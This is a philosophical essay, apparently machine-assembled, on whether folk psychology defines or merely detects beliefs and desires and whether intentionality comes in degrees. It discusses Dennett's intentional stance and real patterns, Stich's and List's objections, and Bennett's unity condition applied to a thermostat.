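# Folk-psychological criteria for intentionality, and whether intentionality comes in degrees

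## What it means to ask whether something has beliefs and desires

People predict and explain what others do by working out what those others believe and want. Philosophers call this practice folk psychology, and some treat it as the test of whether something has beliefs and desires. Others think such a test can at best provide evidence. The dispute covers adult humans, infants, animals and machines, and much of it concerns whether having beliefs is all or nothing.

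*Folk Psychology as a Theory* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1997) gives the example of John, who predicts that Betty will stop at a red traffic signal. He may reason that Betty believes it is safest to stop at red signals, that she wants to be safe, and that, other things being equal, people act to get what they want in light of what they believe. The first two premises attribute a belief and a desire to Betty. The third assumes that people are rational, but only in the modest sense that their actions fit their beliefs and desires, even if those beliefs are false or those desires foolish.

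None of these premises yields a prediction without the others. Someone who believes that it will rain takes an umbrella only if she also thinks that umbrellas keep the water off and would rather stay dry. An observer can therefore change one attributed belief or desire and still explain the behaviour by adjusting another. They could explain why Betty stopped, for example, by supposing that she wants another car to hit her from behind and thinks that stopping will cause this. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, in *Reading minds in behaviour*, looks for a principled way to prevent such trade-offs and finds two partial ones. Observers can tie an animal's beliefs to the facts of its surroundings, given some theory of what it can sense. They can also assume that its desires stay the same over time, unless a known change explains a shift, as when an animal that wanted food an hour ago has since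 eaten its fill.

John may have done none of this reasoning. The philosopher Daniel Hutto suspects that people in John's position rely on the generalization that most drivers stop at red signals. Since this yields the same prediction, a correct prediction does not by itself show that the predictor reasoned about beliefs and desires. Predicting what people will do without considering their beliefs is harder when they are mistaken. In a 1983 experiment by Heinz Wimmer and Joseph Perner, children watched a puppet called Maxi hide his chocolate in a cupboard and go out to play, after which his mother moved it to the refrigerator. Children up to about four typically said that Maxi would look in the refrigerator, while children over five typically said the cupboard. The older children seem to have tracked where Maxi believed the chocolate was, and the younger ones where it actually was. But a child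 could also answer correctly by relying on the generalization that people look for things where they left them, so a single correct answer is weak evidence that the child reasoned about Maxi's beliefs.

### Aboutness, and two words that resemble it

Betty's belief is about traffic signals, and Maxi's is about his chocolate. Intentionality is this property of being about something. The word comes from the Latin *tendere*, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* compares the mind to a bow whose arrows can be aimed at different targets. Franz Brentano, who brought the notion into modern philosophy in 1874, was struck by how odd this relation is, since it can hold even when its object doesn't exist. Cleopatra cannot kiss Caesar unless both of them exist, but a reader can love Anna Karenina even though she is fictional.

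Beliefs and desires both have intentionality, meaning they are about something. According to Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in *Belief*, to believe something is to regard it as true. This takes no reflection. Nearly everyone believes that they have a head, for example, but hardly anyone thinks about it. A person is mistaken if they believe something that isn't true, but not if they want it to be true. An intentional subject is anything that has beliefs, desires or similar states. Sentences and pictures are also about things, but they aren't intentional subjects because they have no such states. On a common view, their aboutness comes from the people who use them.

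In everyday English "intentional" means "on purpose", but intending to do something is only one of the many states that have intentionality. Betty stops on purpose. She does not believe on purpose that the signal is red, but her belief still has intentionality because it is about the signal. Whether a dog has intentionality is therefore a different question from whether it meant to knock over the vase.

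Intentionality also differs from intensionality, spelled with an s, a logical feature of words and sentences. "Creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" apply to the same animals but differ in meaning. In most sentences, a speaker can swap one description of a thing for another without making a true sentence false. If Jill kicked the ball, and the ball is Davy's favourite birthday present, then Jill kicked Davy's favourite birthday present. Belief sentences often don't allow this swap. Lois Lane believes that Superman is strong but does not believe that Clark Kent is strong, although they are the same man.

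This logical feature does not reliably mark out the things that have minds, though Roderick Chisholm proposed tests for intentional phenomena along these lines in 1957. The novelist Romain Gary was also known as Ajar, so anyone who saw Gary saw Ajar, whether or not they knew it. Reports of seeing can therefore allow one name to be swapped for another name of the same thing, even though seeing is plausibly about what is seen. Statements of natural law block the swap, yet they have nothing to do with minds. Reports about a compass also block it, in a way. A compass indicates where the North Pole is, but not where polar bears live, even if they happen to live at the Pole.

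"Folk psychology" has at least three meanings in the literature: the human capacity to predict and explain behaviour and attribute mental states, a theory of behaviour that the brain may contain, and the platitudes about the mind that ordinary people would endorse. The argument over criteria depends only on the everyday practice of predicting and explaining behaviour in terms of beliefs, desires and other mental states, whatever in the brain makes that practice possible.

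Folk psychology works by ascription, which means saying that something believes or wants such and such. People readily say that a dog wants a bone or that a chess program is thinking about its next move. Some of these ascriptions are metaphors and others are probably meant literally, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that even the literal ascriptions to animals could all be false. The fact that an ascription sounds natural therefore doesn't show that it is true. Its wording also doesn't have to match anything in the subject's mind. A mother may report that her small son finds Mrs. Sanchez too strict even if he has never learned his teacher's name, and people must constantly take the same liberty when they describe what a dog believes.

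### Three things that come in degrees

"Degree of belief" usually means confidence, or credence in technical usage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the example of Jessie, who believes, as a historical conjecture, that Stalin started out as a Tsarist agent planted in the Bolshevik party. She is more confident that her son is at school, which she takes for granted, and almost certain that she is eating a tomato. Credence measures confidence on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). If someone thinks a restaurant is three times as likely to be open as closed, her credence *c* that it is open satisfies *c* = 3(1 − *c*), so *c* = 0.75. On the standard account, she should pay up to 75 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if the restaurant is open and nothing if it is closed.

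Credence does not measure how much of a believer someone is. Jessie is as much a believer when she guesses about Stalin as when she bites the tomato. Credence may not even indicate whether someone believes a given thing. Some philosophers find it natural to say that the holder of one ticket in a large, fair lottery, with a credence of 0.9999 that the ticket will lose, does not believe that it will lose but regards the matter as open. The same person may believe outright that her son is at school, even though her credence in that is a good deal lower.

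Most theories of what makes a state about something do not cover credence, which is a further reason to explain how confident a subject is separately from what its states are about. Tang, in *Intentionality and Partial Belief*, examines Robert Stalnaker's proposal that a person believes that P in virtue of being in a state that, under optimal conditions, she would be in only if P were true, and because P was true. Applied to a credence of 0.01, this absurdly implies that, under optimal conditions, whatever she thinks is a hundred-to-one shot is true. Restricting the theory to high credences does not solve the problem, because credences of 0.7 and 0.8 can be different states with the same content. The difference can affect action. For example, an animal might be sure that there is food either to the right or to the left, and that food on the left would be worth three times as much. With a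 credence of 0.7 in "right", going left has the higher expected value (0.3 × 3 = 0.9, against 0.7). At 0.8, the animal should go right (0.8, against 0.2 × 3 = 0.6). In both cases its credence is about the same thing, food to the right.

How fully someone holds a particular belief is a separate question. A small child learns to say "Daddy is a doctor" well before she has much idea what a doctor is, and she comes to understand it as an adult does over some years. Stalnaker, developing an example of Daniel Dennett's, suggests that at some point along the way it is best to say that she "half" believes it. She may be fully confident throughout, but she only partly understands what she is confident of. She can rule out some of the ways in which Daddy might fail to be a doctor, such as driving a bus for a living, but not others, such as wearing the white coat without ever having trained. Eric Schwitzgebel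 uses a more general term, "in-between belief", for states in which it is not quite right to say either that a person believes something or that the person does not.

The child is nonetheless clearly an intentional subject, with thousands of beliefs about her toys and her lunch. It is less clear how far a thermostat is one. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) is willing for the sake of argument to give it about half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on. He then takes most of that back, because the thermostat has no concept of heat or of boilers, and the same mechanism wired to other parts could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. Suppose the device gains an eye that can recognise shivering people, enough geography to conclude that Winnipeg in December is cold, and the ability to buy fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. With each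 addition, there are fewer other jobs it could do without reorganisation, and there is better reason to say that its states are about this room and its heating. Dennett finds "no magic moment" in the series at which real representation of the world begins. He sees the differences between the thermostat and a human being as very great, but still differences of degree.

One can accept every step of that story without accepting its conclusion. The device certainly gets more complicated, but the dispute is over whether it also becomes more of a believer, becomes one at some particular step, or never becomes one. Arguments about whether intentionality comes in degrees concern how fully a subject holds a belief and, above all, how far something is an intentional subject at all. Credence matters to these arguments mainly because it is easily confused with either of those.

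### How to tell, and what it consists in

A doctor may diagnose a viral infection from a fever and a blood test, but the infection itself consists in the presence of the virus. Folk psychology might similarly supply a working criterion for telling which things have beliefs, or it might define what having a belief is. Philosophers agree that if a person is disposed to act as though it were raining, that is good evidence that they believe it is, but they disagree about whether the disposition is the belief itself or only an outward sign of it.

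The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on belief illustrates the difference between a definition of belief and a criterion for it with Rudolfo, who steps out of a spacecraft, settles in the United States and becomes a tax lawyer, a football fan and a Democratic Party activist. Nobody knows what is inside his head. If belief consists in behaving and being disposed to behave as he does, then Rudolfo believes that tax returns are due on April 15, whatever is inside his head. If such behavior is only a criterion for belief, examining his insides might show that he doesn't believe it. The opposite case is a Muscovite in 1937 who thinks Stalin's purges are wrong but keeps it to himself. A criterion based on conduct can miss him, because tests sometimes miss cases, but a definition has to include him, either by counting what he would say in a safer political climate or what he feels and says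 to himself in silence.

Dennett moved from one use to the other. *Intentional Systems* (1971) is about systems whose behaviour people can, at least sometimes, explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to them. An early passage by Dennett, quoted in Stephen Stich's *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), treats it as a pragmatic question whether a thing is such a system, and sets aside whether it really has beliefs. Ten years after *Intentional Systems*, Dennett held that being reliably predictable in this way is all there is to being a true believer. The abstract of his *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988) calls anything so predictable an intentional system, "whatever its innards".

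Whether folk psychology provides evidence of beliefs and desires or defines what it is to have them affects whether intentionality comes in degrees. Belief-desire prediction works very well for some things and only a little for others. If its success is only evidence, a middling result leaves the observer unsure, but the fact itself may still be a plain yes or no, just as a blood test can come back faint even though the patient either has the virus or does not. If its success is the definition, a thing with a middling result is a middling case of having beliefs and desires. A philosopher could avoid that conclusion by setting a cut-off, but the cut-off would need its own justification.

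Interpretivists such as Dennett and Donald Davidson hold that a thing has beliefs and desires if an interpreter can make good sense of its behaviour by ascribing them. Dennett calls this method of predicting behaviour the intentional stance. Bennett's *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* adds a unity condition, which requires the ascriptions to group behaviour that no single mechanistic generalization covers. His *Folk-Psychological Explanations* argues that a thermostat fails this condition because its switch just closes at 66 degrees and opens at 70. Others list several conditions and hold that a thing is an intentional subject to the extent that it meets them. Dispositionalists hold that to believe something is to be disposed to act, infer and (on some versions) feel in the ways typical of that belief, and a person may fit this pattern only in part. Representationalists such as Jerry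 Fodor require an internal representation that plays the right role, which suggests that a thing either has a belief or doesn't. But Fred Dretske, also a representationalist, thought that exactly how rich a creature's representations must be was a question of terminology. Eliminativists such as Paul Churchland reject all of these positions and hold that folk psychology is a false theory and nothing has beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* (2003) covers this view.

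## The view that being predictable by beliefs and desires is what counts

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett describes three stances a chess player can take to predict a computer opponent's next move. One is the intentional stance, which means treating the computer as having beliefs and desires. On his account, whether a system has beliefs depends on how well its behavior can be predicted this way.

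A player who takes the physical stance predicts the machine's move from its physical state and the laws of nature. She would have to trace the energy from her keystrokes through every circuit until the machine typed its reply. This would work in principle, but a computer has far too many physical variables for anyone to do it. People mostly take the physical stance when something breaks, which they cannot predict from the other stances. For example, they say that a machine won't answer because there is flood water in it.

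From the design stance, she ignores the materials and relies on what the parts are for. If she knows the program, she can work out the machine's move by following the instructions herself, as long as nothing breaks. People predict alarm clocks this way. In *True Believers*, Dennett points out that they can tell when a clock will ring by glancing at the dial, whether it runs on a spring or a battery. If someone fills the clock with liquid helium, they have to go back to predicting its behavior from physics.

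By 1971 the best chess programs were too complex for even their own designers to predict from the design stance. A human opponent's best hope was to take the intentional stance, asking which move would be most rational given the machine's goals, the rules of chess and the information the machine had. That information might include facts about her, such as that she cannot see four moves ahead. Like the design stance, the intentional stance assumes that the machine works as designed, but it also assumes that the design is good. If the program is flawed, a player who asks what would be rational will not foresee the flawed move, though she could have predicted it by following the program step by step.

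The intentional stance seldom lets a player predict the machine's exact move. In a typical position, many moves are legal but perhaps only half a dozen are reasonable, and ruling out the rest helps her a great deal. Her prediction is the same whether she calls the machine's information "beliefs" or something more cautious, but she has to assume that the machine can use the information. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett contrasts this with a sheikh who owns the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* but knows no English, and so possesses its information only in a sense too weak to guide what he does.

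### How an intentional prediction works

A mouse can see a cat waiting at the mousehole on its left and cheese at the one on its right. Nearly anyone can say which way it will go, without knowing anything about maze experiments or the mouse's training. The prediction has four steps:

1. Treat the mouse as a rational agent.
2. Work out what it ought to believe, given where it is. It can see both holes, so it believes that there is a cat to the left and cheese to the right.
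3. Work out what it ought to want, given its needs. It wants to eat and to avoid danger.
4. Work out what a rational agent with those beliefs and desires would do. It would go right.

In the last step, the predictor also assumes some logic. The mouse has to get from "there is a cat to the left" and "if there is a cat to the left, I had better not go left" to the conclusion that it had better not go left. *Intentional Systems* does not require mice to contemplate logical truths. The predictor can credit the mouse with a rule that takes it straight from seeing a cat on the left to avoiding the left. But she has to assume that the mouse draws the relevant conclusions somehow. Otherwise it could have all these beliefs and desires and still walk up to the cat, and she could not use them to predict what it will do.

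In *True Believers*, Dennett gives more detailed rules for working out what a subject believes. The main one is to ascribe belief in all the truths that bear on the subject's interests and that its experience has made available to it. People in a crowded room could easily find out the ratio of spectacle-wearers to trouser-wearers, but they usually form no belief about it because they don't care. The rule ascribes slightly too much, since everyone forgets things, and it never ascribes a false belief. Ascribing a false belief requires a special explanation of how the subject came to hold it, and that explanation consists mostly of true beliefs. A man who wrongly believes that there is a snake on the barstool is right that he seems to see one and that he is sitting less than a yard away. Dennett guesses that the main rule covers more than nine-tenths of what a person believes, though he doubts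 that anyone could count beliefs.

The predictor attributes desires by similar rules, starting with survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, then adding whatever the subject thinks will help it get these. Language allows much more specific desires, such as for a two-egg mushroom omelette with half a bottle of lightly chilled white Burgundy. It also makes desires look more exact than they are. Someone who asks for baked beans would be baffled if the waiter asked how many. Dennett thinks words make beliefs look too exact as well, which tempts people to picture beliefs as sentences stored in the head.

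Beliefs and desires depend on each other in these predictions, which creates the trade-offs that worried Bennett. Dennett's remedy relies on natural selection. Suppose explorers land on a planet whose inhabitants look nothing like any animal on Earth. If those creatures evolved, they probably respond sensibly to the common dangers and opportunities around them. The explorers can therefore work out what the creatures need, then which information would be useful to them, and start making predictions without assuming that the creatures share any human tastes or feelings.

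The psychologist B. F. Skinner hoped to predict an animal's movements directly from the stimuli it received, without appealing to beliefs and desires. Dennett imagines a mouse that has learned to take exactly four steps and press a bar with its nose. If someone moves the bar an inch further away, a law linking the stimulus to those movements implies that the mouse will take four steps and jab its nose into empty air. Dennett expects it to take a fifth step. A Skinnerian could answer that the mouse has learned to bring about a result, the bar going down, rather than a set of movements. Dennett replies with the example of a man who has learned to press the button under the longer of two pictures. If the man had learned to respond to actual length, an optical illusion about length could not fool him, but obviously it would. His choice depends on which picture he believes is longer. Dennett reports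 no tests of either thought experiment, but it is hard to believe that either would turn out differently.

### Why the lectern does not qualify

Dennett takes reliable predictability from the intentional stance to be all there is to being a believer, so it matters how widely the stance works. It works at least a little on a surprising range of things. If a clam believes there is danger nearby, we can predict that it will keep its shell shut until it is convinced the danger has passed. We can advise growers in places with late spring storms to plant apple varieties that are cautious about concluding that it is spring. An electrician once told Dennett that lightning always wants the best path to the ground, but that people can trick it into taking another.

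One might wonder whether anything fails the test. Dennett imagines that the lectern at which he is speaking believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, as the lectern does.

He answers that the audience learns nothing from this prediction. They already knew that the lectern would stay where it was, and they chose a belief and a desire to fit. If someone carries the lectern next door, the audience has to make up a new belief for it. With the mouse, if the cat and the cheese change places, the same rules yield a new prediction, which the mouse's behavior could prove wrong.

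This answer seems to make belief depend on who is watching. An engineer can understand a thermostat without ascribing any beliefs to it. A sufficiently clever physicist who knew the state of every particle and all the laws of nature could likewise predict a human being without ascribing beliefs to her. If believers are the things for which observers need the intentional stance, then a person could be a believer to her neighbours but not to the physicist. Dennett rejects this conclusion. He says that people are free to adopt the stance or not, but how well it would work if they did is an objective fact.

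### What beings who could predict every particle would miss

The philosopher Robert Nozick raised this difficulty with a story about Martians who can predict everything people do, down to next week's closing prices on Wall Street, by calculating the movements of particles. They don't need to attribute beliefs and desires to people to do this. Dennett replies that the Martians would still be missing something.

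Suppose that the Martians watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors and predict exactly how his fingers will move on the telephone and how his vocal cords will vibrate. He or another broker could have placed the same order with different movements, and the effect on the market would have been the same. If the Martians do not see that all these movements are ways of ordering 500 shares, they have missed a real regularity. Bennett's unity condition requires a similar grouping.

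Dennett then imagines a prediction contest. An Earthling overhears Mrs. Gardner on the telephone, telling her husband to pick up some wine because he is bringing his boss home to dinner. The Earthling predicts that within the hour a car will stop in the drive and two people will get out, one of them with a bottle. A Martian makes the same prediction, but only after calculating a vast number of events, including how the car brakes at a junction five miles away and so avoids a collision. The Earthling's success looks like magic to the Martian.

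The Martians could presumably also calculate what would have happened if the broker had moved his fingers differently. If they did this often enough and grouped the results, they would find the regularity. The example therefore shows that the regularity exists, but not that physics would keep the Martians from finding it. Dennett also notes a flaw in his story, since a Martian who bets against an Earthling is already treating the Earthling as a believer. He concludes that beings who theorise and communicate cannot avoid taking the intentional stance towards themselves and one another, so the Martians must at least have the concept of belief.

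### When a pattern is real

Nozick's objection fails only if the regularity is really there and not just a habit of the observer. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, introduces a test for this with six computer-printed frames, each with ten rows of ninety dots. In each row, ten black dots alternate with ten white ones, making five black bars. The program then switched the color of some dots at random, from 1% of them in the clearest frame to 50% in the worst, where no trace of the bars remains.

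The test is how much information it takes to send someone an exact copy of a frame. The simplest method is to list the dots one by one, which takes one bit, or one yes-or-no answer, for each dot, so 900 bits for any frame. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin defines a series as random if no description of it is shorter than such a list. On Dennett's criterion, a pattern is real if some description that uses it is shorter than the list, whether or not anyone ever finds that description. A short name such as "F" does not count as a shorter description, because the naming system would have to cover all 2⁹⁰⁰ possible frames, and the names would then need 900 bits too.

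Dennett gives no figures for the noisy frames, and the arithmetic that follows is not his. Suppose that the receiver already knows about the bars and knows that a share *q* of the dots is flipped. The sender only has to say which dots those are. With the best possible code, reporting something that has probability *p* takes log₂(1/*p*) bits, so likely things take fewer bits than unlikely ones. If *q* is 10%, each of the 810 dots that fit the bars takes about 0.15 bits and each of the 90 flipped dots takes about 3.32 bits, for a total of 422 bits. The general formula is 900 × *H*(*q*), where *H*(*q*) = *q* log₂(1/*q*) + (1 − *q*) log₂(1/(1 − *q*)) is the binary entropy.

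| Share of dots flipped | Bits with the best code | Bits saved out of 900 | Bits if the sender lists each flipped dot by number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 73 | 827 | 90 |
| 10% | 422 | 478 | 900 |
| 25% | 730 | 170 | 2,250 |
| 50% | 900 | 0 | 4,500 |

The last column assumes ten bits per number, which is enough to number 900 dots. Dennett illustrates his criterion with this kind of description, which gives the bars and then lists the exceptions. It works well with 1% of the dots flipped but saves nothing at 10%, so the bars count as real in the noisier frames only because better codes exist. None of the figures include the bits needed to describe the bars. One of Dennett's frames has 33% of its dots flipped, which leaves a saving of about 77 bits, and describing the bars could use up a good part of that. Near the limit, then, whether a pattern is real can depend on the code. The criterion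 gives a yes or a no, but the amount saved shrinks gradually as the noise increases.

A pattern can be present in data even if people can't see it. The bars are obvious on the page because human eyes are good at finding edges. If someone rewrote a frame with 10% noise as a string of base-16 digits, hardly anyone would notice the pattern, although the data would be the same.

Dennett uses the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway, to extend his argument from patterns of dots to minds. The game has a grid of square cells, each of which is on or off. At every tick, a cell's next state depends on how many of its eight neighbours are on. If two are on, the cell stays as it is. If three are on, it is on at the next tick. Otherwise it is off. Small shapes can travel across the grid under this rule, and mathematicians have proved that enough of them could make up a general-purpose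 computer. One estimate is that such a machine would need about 10¹³ cells, which would make it about three kilometres across on a screen with cells a millimetre wide.

That computer could play chess. Someone who did not know this could predict every cell perfectly by applying the rule, but she would have to follow trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of ticks. Someone who did know could look for a good chess move and work out in her head what the cells would probably do next. She would sometimes be wrong, because the program might play badly or stray shapes might collide with the machine. The example is useful because there is still a chess player to find in a world where nothing is hidden or left to chance and the physics is complete without mentioning one.

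The comparison with people is looser, because the dot test concerns exact copies, whereas someone who predicts that a man will duck when a brick flies at him does not describe most of the man's particles. Dennett allows for descriptions that give only the pattern and how noisy it is, but nobody has calculated how many bits we would save by describing a person in terms of beliefs and desires. He claims only that his view of belief is quite possibly right, because a parallel view is demonstrably right about simpler cases.

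Later philosophers have tried to make the criterion more precise. Manolo Martínez and a co-author derive a criterion from conditional Kolmogorov complexity, which is roughly the length of the shortest program that produces one set of data from another. Millhouse (2021) thinks it is unclear how far Dennett's account commits him to the reality of beliefs, and suggests asking instead how hard it is to interpret a physical system faithfully as having a given pattern. If the pattern is really present, a short program should be enough to interpret the system that way.

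Dennett accepts that the same data can contain more than one real pattern. In his example, Jones and Brown interpret their friend Ella differently, and both predict her well over many years. But they disagree about some important things, such as whether she will kill herself, which Brown predicts and Jones does not. If she does, Jones may still have been right on other occasions when Brown was wrong, and each can treat his own failures as noise. Dennett holds that there may be no fact about which of them has described her real beliefs. Davidson compares rival interpretations to Fahrenheit and Celsius. Dennett thinks this comparison is too weak, because the two scales never lead to different predictions, whereas Jones's and Brown's interpretations do. On his view, Ella can definitely be a believer even if some of what she believes is indeterminate.

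### Stich's objection that people are often irrational

Observers who take the intentional stance ascribe the beliefs that a subject ought to have, but people often lack those beliefs. In *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?*, Stich describes a growing number of experiments on human reasoning whose results "would appall Aristotle", who thought of man as the rational animal. In *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, Stich criticizes Dennett's "unfortunate infatuation with idealized rationality" and proposes a "derationalized" version of the theory.

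Suppose a customer pays for a seven-dollar book with a ten-dollar note, gets two dollars back, counts them and leaves satisfied. She knew the price and what she had paid, so she ought to have believed that the shop owed her three dollars, but it would be a mistake to ascribe that belief to her. Yet her friends would easily understand her in the ordinary way, by saying that she got her sums wrong and thought the change was right.

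Much of Dennett's answer was already in *Intentional Systems*. The predictor assumes perfect rationality only as a starting point. If a prediction fails, she first asks whether the subject missed something or wanted something else, and only then whether he reasons badly. If he does, she can adjust for it. For example, if a creature draws a certain kind of inference about food but not about danger, she can replace the general rule of logic with separate rules for each topic. But each change makes her predictions more cumbersome, and after enough changes she is predicting from the design stance. Dennett's example is an asylum attendant who manages a patient by knowing that the patient will do the opposite of whatever anyone suggests.

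Dennett adds in *True Believers* that when people deceive themselves or seem to hold contradictory beliefs, there may be no fact of the matter about exactly what they believe. This fits the customer fairly well. She clearly believed that her change was right. It is less clear whether she believed that ten minus seven is two, had lost track of the price for a moment, or had no particular belief about the sum.

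The reply works for occasional slips, since a real pattern can tolerate some noise, but systematic mistakes are harder to accommodate. If people repeatedly make the same error, someone who knows about it can predict them better than someone who assumes they are rational, and can still do so in terms of their beliefs and desires. Stich can say that this is just folk psychology without the idealisation, while Dennett can say that the predictor has begun to rely on how people are built, and so has moved to the design stance. This dispute affects whether irrational people are believers to a lesser degree. If the intentional stance needs rationality, people become less predictable from it the worse they reason, which makes them poorer examples of believers on Dennett's definition. On Stich's approach, a person who reasons badly can have beliefs as fully as anyone else.

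Stich's other complaint is that Dennett treats beliefs as useful fictions. He quotes Dennett's example of Mary and two robots, Ruth and Sally. Ruth's internal processes closely match Mary's. Sally responds to the same inputs with the same actions but computes them differently, so her delays and slips may differ from Mary's. Someone using the intentional stance would predict the actions of all three equally well and ascribe the same beliefs to each. Ascribing beliefs in this way therefore gives almost no information about internal processes.

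Stich recognises that Dennett's view has an advantage. Two people who both believe that snow is white may turn out to share no type of brain state and no program. If the belief had to be a shared brain state or program, this discovery would imply that they do not both have it. On Dennett's view, they could still both have it. According to a teaching outline by Protevi (2016), Dennett ends *True Believers* by crediting evolution with making people rational enough for the stance to work, and leaves open how their brains achieve this. Sentence-like representations in the brain may be part of the explanation, but Dennett treats that as a promising hypothesis, not as part of what belief is.

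### Predictability as evidence instead of a definition

In *Can AI systems have free will?* (2025), the philosopher Christian List accepts the intentional stance as a test for intentional agency but rejects it as a definition. He needs a test because he takes being an intentional agent to be one of three conditions for free will. He notes that as late as 2009 Dennett counted anything whose behavior the stance usefully predicts as an intentional system "by definition". List thinks many people will find that this makes agency depend too much on the observer.

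List himself takes success from the intentional stance to indicate a real capacity. He compares it to a driving licence, which is evidence of the ability to drive but not the ability itself, since someone can hold a licence after forgetting how to drive or drive well without one. He also compares agency to gravity. Physicists have good reason to believe in gravity because it explains how things move, and the success of the intentional stance similarly supports belief in agency, especially when no other explanation works.

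The phrase "in the eye of the beholder" is somewhat unfair to Dennett, who insists that the success of the stance is an objective fact. He also holds that beliefs make a difference to what happens. A restaurant sign that says "Free Lunch" will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and Dennett explains this by what people take the sign to mean, since changing the colour of the letters would matter much less. List makes a similar point about raising his arm to vote. He would not have raised it without the intention to vote yes, and he still would have raised it with that intention in slightly different circumstances. The exact state of his brain is too specific to explain this, because he would also have raised his arm if a few neurons had fired differently.

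Dennett and List mainly disagree about whether something could be thoroughly predictable from the intentional stance and yet lack beliefs. Dennett's view rules this out, but List's reading allows it, so a puppet or a giant table of stored answers might pass the test without believing anything. However, an indicator is most useful when there is another way to check what it indicates, as when an examiner who doubts a driving licence asks its holder to drive. A comparable check for agency requires an account of what the capacity is apart from the predictions. List describes beliefs as representations of how things are and desires as representations of how things should be, so his reading still needs an account of when an internal state represents anything.

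List allows that this capacity can itself vary, with some systems having a rich form of intentional agency and others a narrow one.

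## The view that intentionality comes in degrees set by the conditions met

If some systems have a richer form of agency than others, as List allows, the poorer ones presumably lack something. One way to identify it is to ask what makes belief-desire prediction work. Such prediction works better when a creature pursues its goals by varied means, changes course on new evidence, and has beliefs that fit together. A creature can do well on one of these conditions and badly on another. This suggests that the degree to which something is an intentional subject depends on which conditions it meets and how fully, and that there is no further fact about its intentionality to find out.

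The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Ascribing beliefs and desires to a thing predicts and explains its behaviour to the extent that several conditions hold.
2. These conditions can hold separately, and some of them can hold more or less.
3. The folk-psychological criterion does not single out any one condition, or any level of it, as the one that decides whether a thing has beliefs and desires.
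4. There is nothing more to having beliefs and desires than meeting that criterion.
5. So, beyond a thing's profile of conditions (which ones it meets, and how far), there is no further yes-or-no fact about whether it is an intentional subject.

The argument draws on both Dennett and Bennett, though neither sets it out in these steps. Its opponents reject different premises. Eliminativists reject premise 1 because they think folk psychology is a false theory and so explains nothing, even if it is useful. Davidson rejects part of premise 2 because he thinks a creature can have one belief only if it has many others that fit together, so no believer could lack coherence altogether. He also holds that having beliefs requires having the concept of belief, which contradicts premise 3 by making one condition decisive. Fred Adams contradicts premise 3 too, by requiring representations built from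 concepts. List rejects premise 4 because he takes successful prediction to be only evidence of agency. Fodor, who requires the right kind of internal representation, also rejects it.

Premise 4 raises the old question of whether folk psychology defines belief or only helps people detect it. Premises 2 and 3 depend more on examples.

### A thermostat with more and more to do

Because the plain thermostat has no concept of heat or of boilers, Dennett replaces the words in its supposed beliefs with placeholder letters. The thermostat can "believe" that the A is too F or too G, and that to make the A more F it should do K. Nothing inside the device determines what these letters stand for. With the usual wiring, A is a room, F is hot and K is turning on the boiler, but if the device were connected to a float and a valve, A could be a tank and F could be full. The device's state is about a particular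 boiler only because someone connected the device to that boiler.

He then fills in the blanks by adding the eye, the knowledge of geography and the ability to buy fuel. The eye has to be a general visual system, which takes far more internal machinery than a detector of shivering. Each new source of information and each new decision to make connects the same internal state to more states. It was at first little more than the position of a switch, but it now follows from some states and leads to others, as beliefs do.

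Dennett borrows the logician's idea of a model, a way of matching symbols to things in the world that makes the sentences containing those symbols true. The plain thermostat has many equally good models, and each addition to it leaves fewer. Eventually only one is left in practice, though others always remain possible in principle. At that point Dennett is willing to say that the device has beliefs about heat and about the particular room it is in.

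The additions also make the device more sensitive to its surroundings. A plain thermostat moved from a room to a water tank would carry on as before, but the enriched device would detect the change and go into a different state. People are more sensitive still, but not perfectly so. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet exactly like Earth except that what its inhabitants call water has a different chemical make-up. A person moved there overnight would not notice, just as the plain thermostat would not detect its move to the tank. Dennett concludes that the same principles determine what human beliefs and thermostat states are about, and that people and thermostats differ in how closely new surroundings must match the old ones for the change to go undetected. He adds that this difference is so great that understanding how a thermostat works tells us very little about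 how a person does.

The series makes it hard to pick a step at which belief begins. But it does not test the conditions one at a time, because new senses, actions and inferences are added together. It also measures how specific the device's states are, and someone could agree that specificity increases gradually but still insist that the device either has genuine representations or has none. Dennett would answer that an internal feature counts as a representation only because of its role in regulating the behaviour of something that the intentional stance already predicts. If so, nobody could identify the representations first and use them to decide when belief begins. But this answer relies on premise 4, so it will not persuade anyone who rejects that premise.

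### The unity condition

Bennett thinks Dennett should not have extended intentionality to things as simple as thermostats. He starts by asking what ever justifies explaining an animal's movements by its beliefs and desires, when chemical explanations are more precise and rest on wider and deeper principles.

One possible reason for explaining movements by beliefs and desires is that some movements have no chemical explanation, but Bennett says that nobody believes this today. Another is that people often don't know the chemistry, which is true but makes talk of beliefs a stopgap. A third is that people may describe things however they like, without justification. Some of Dennett's remarks sound like this to Bennett, who thinks they are what infuriates some readers. Bennett's own answer is that belief-desire explanations group together behaviour that chemistry does not. An animal looking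 for food may run, dig, climb or keep still, prompted by various sights, smells and sounds. These episodes share no physical feature that isn't also found in plenty of behaviour unrelated to food, but each time the animal does what it thinks will get it food. An observer who sees this can predict that "it will go after that rabbit somehow" without knowing which muscles it will use.

Bennett turns this answer into a requirement, the unity condition. A system has genuine intentionality only if some class of its inputs and outputs meets both parts of the following test:

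- The whole class falls under one belief-desire account. There is a single kind of goal, G, such that each time the system acted as it did because it thought that this was the way to get G.
- The class does not fall under any one mechanistic generalization.

The thermostat fails the second part because the rule for when its switch opens and closes covers everything it does, and an engineer can explain that rule without treating any temperature as a goal. Bennett concludes that the belief-desire account of the thermostat is false.

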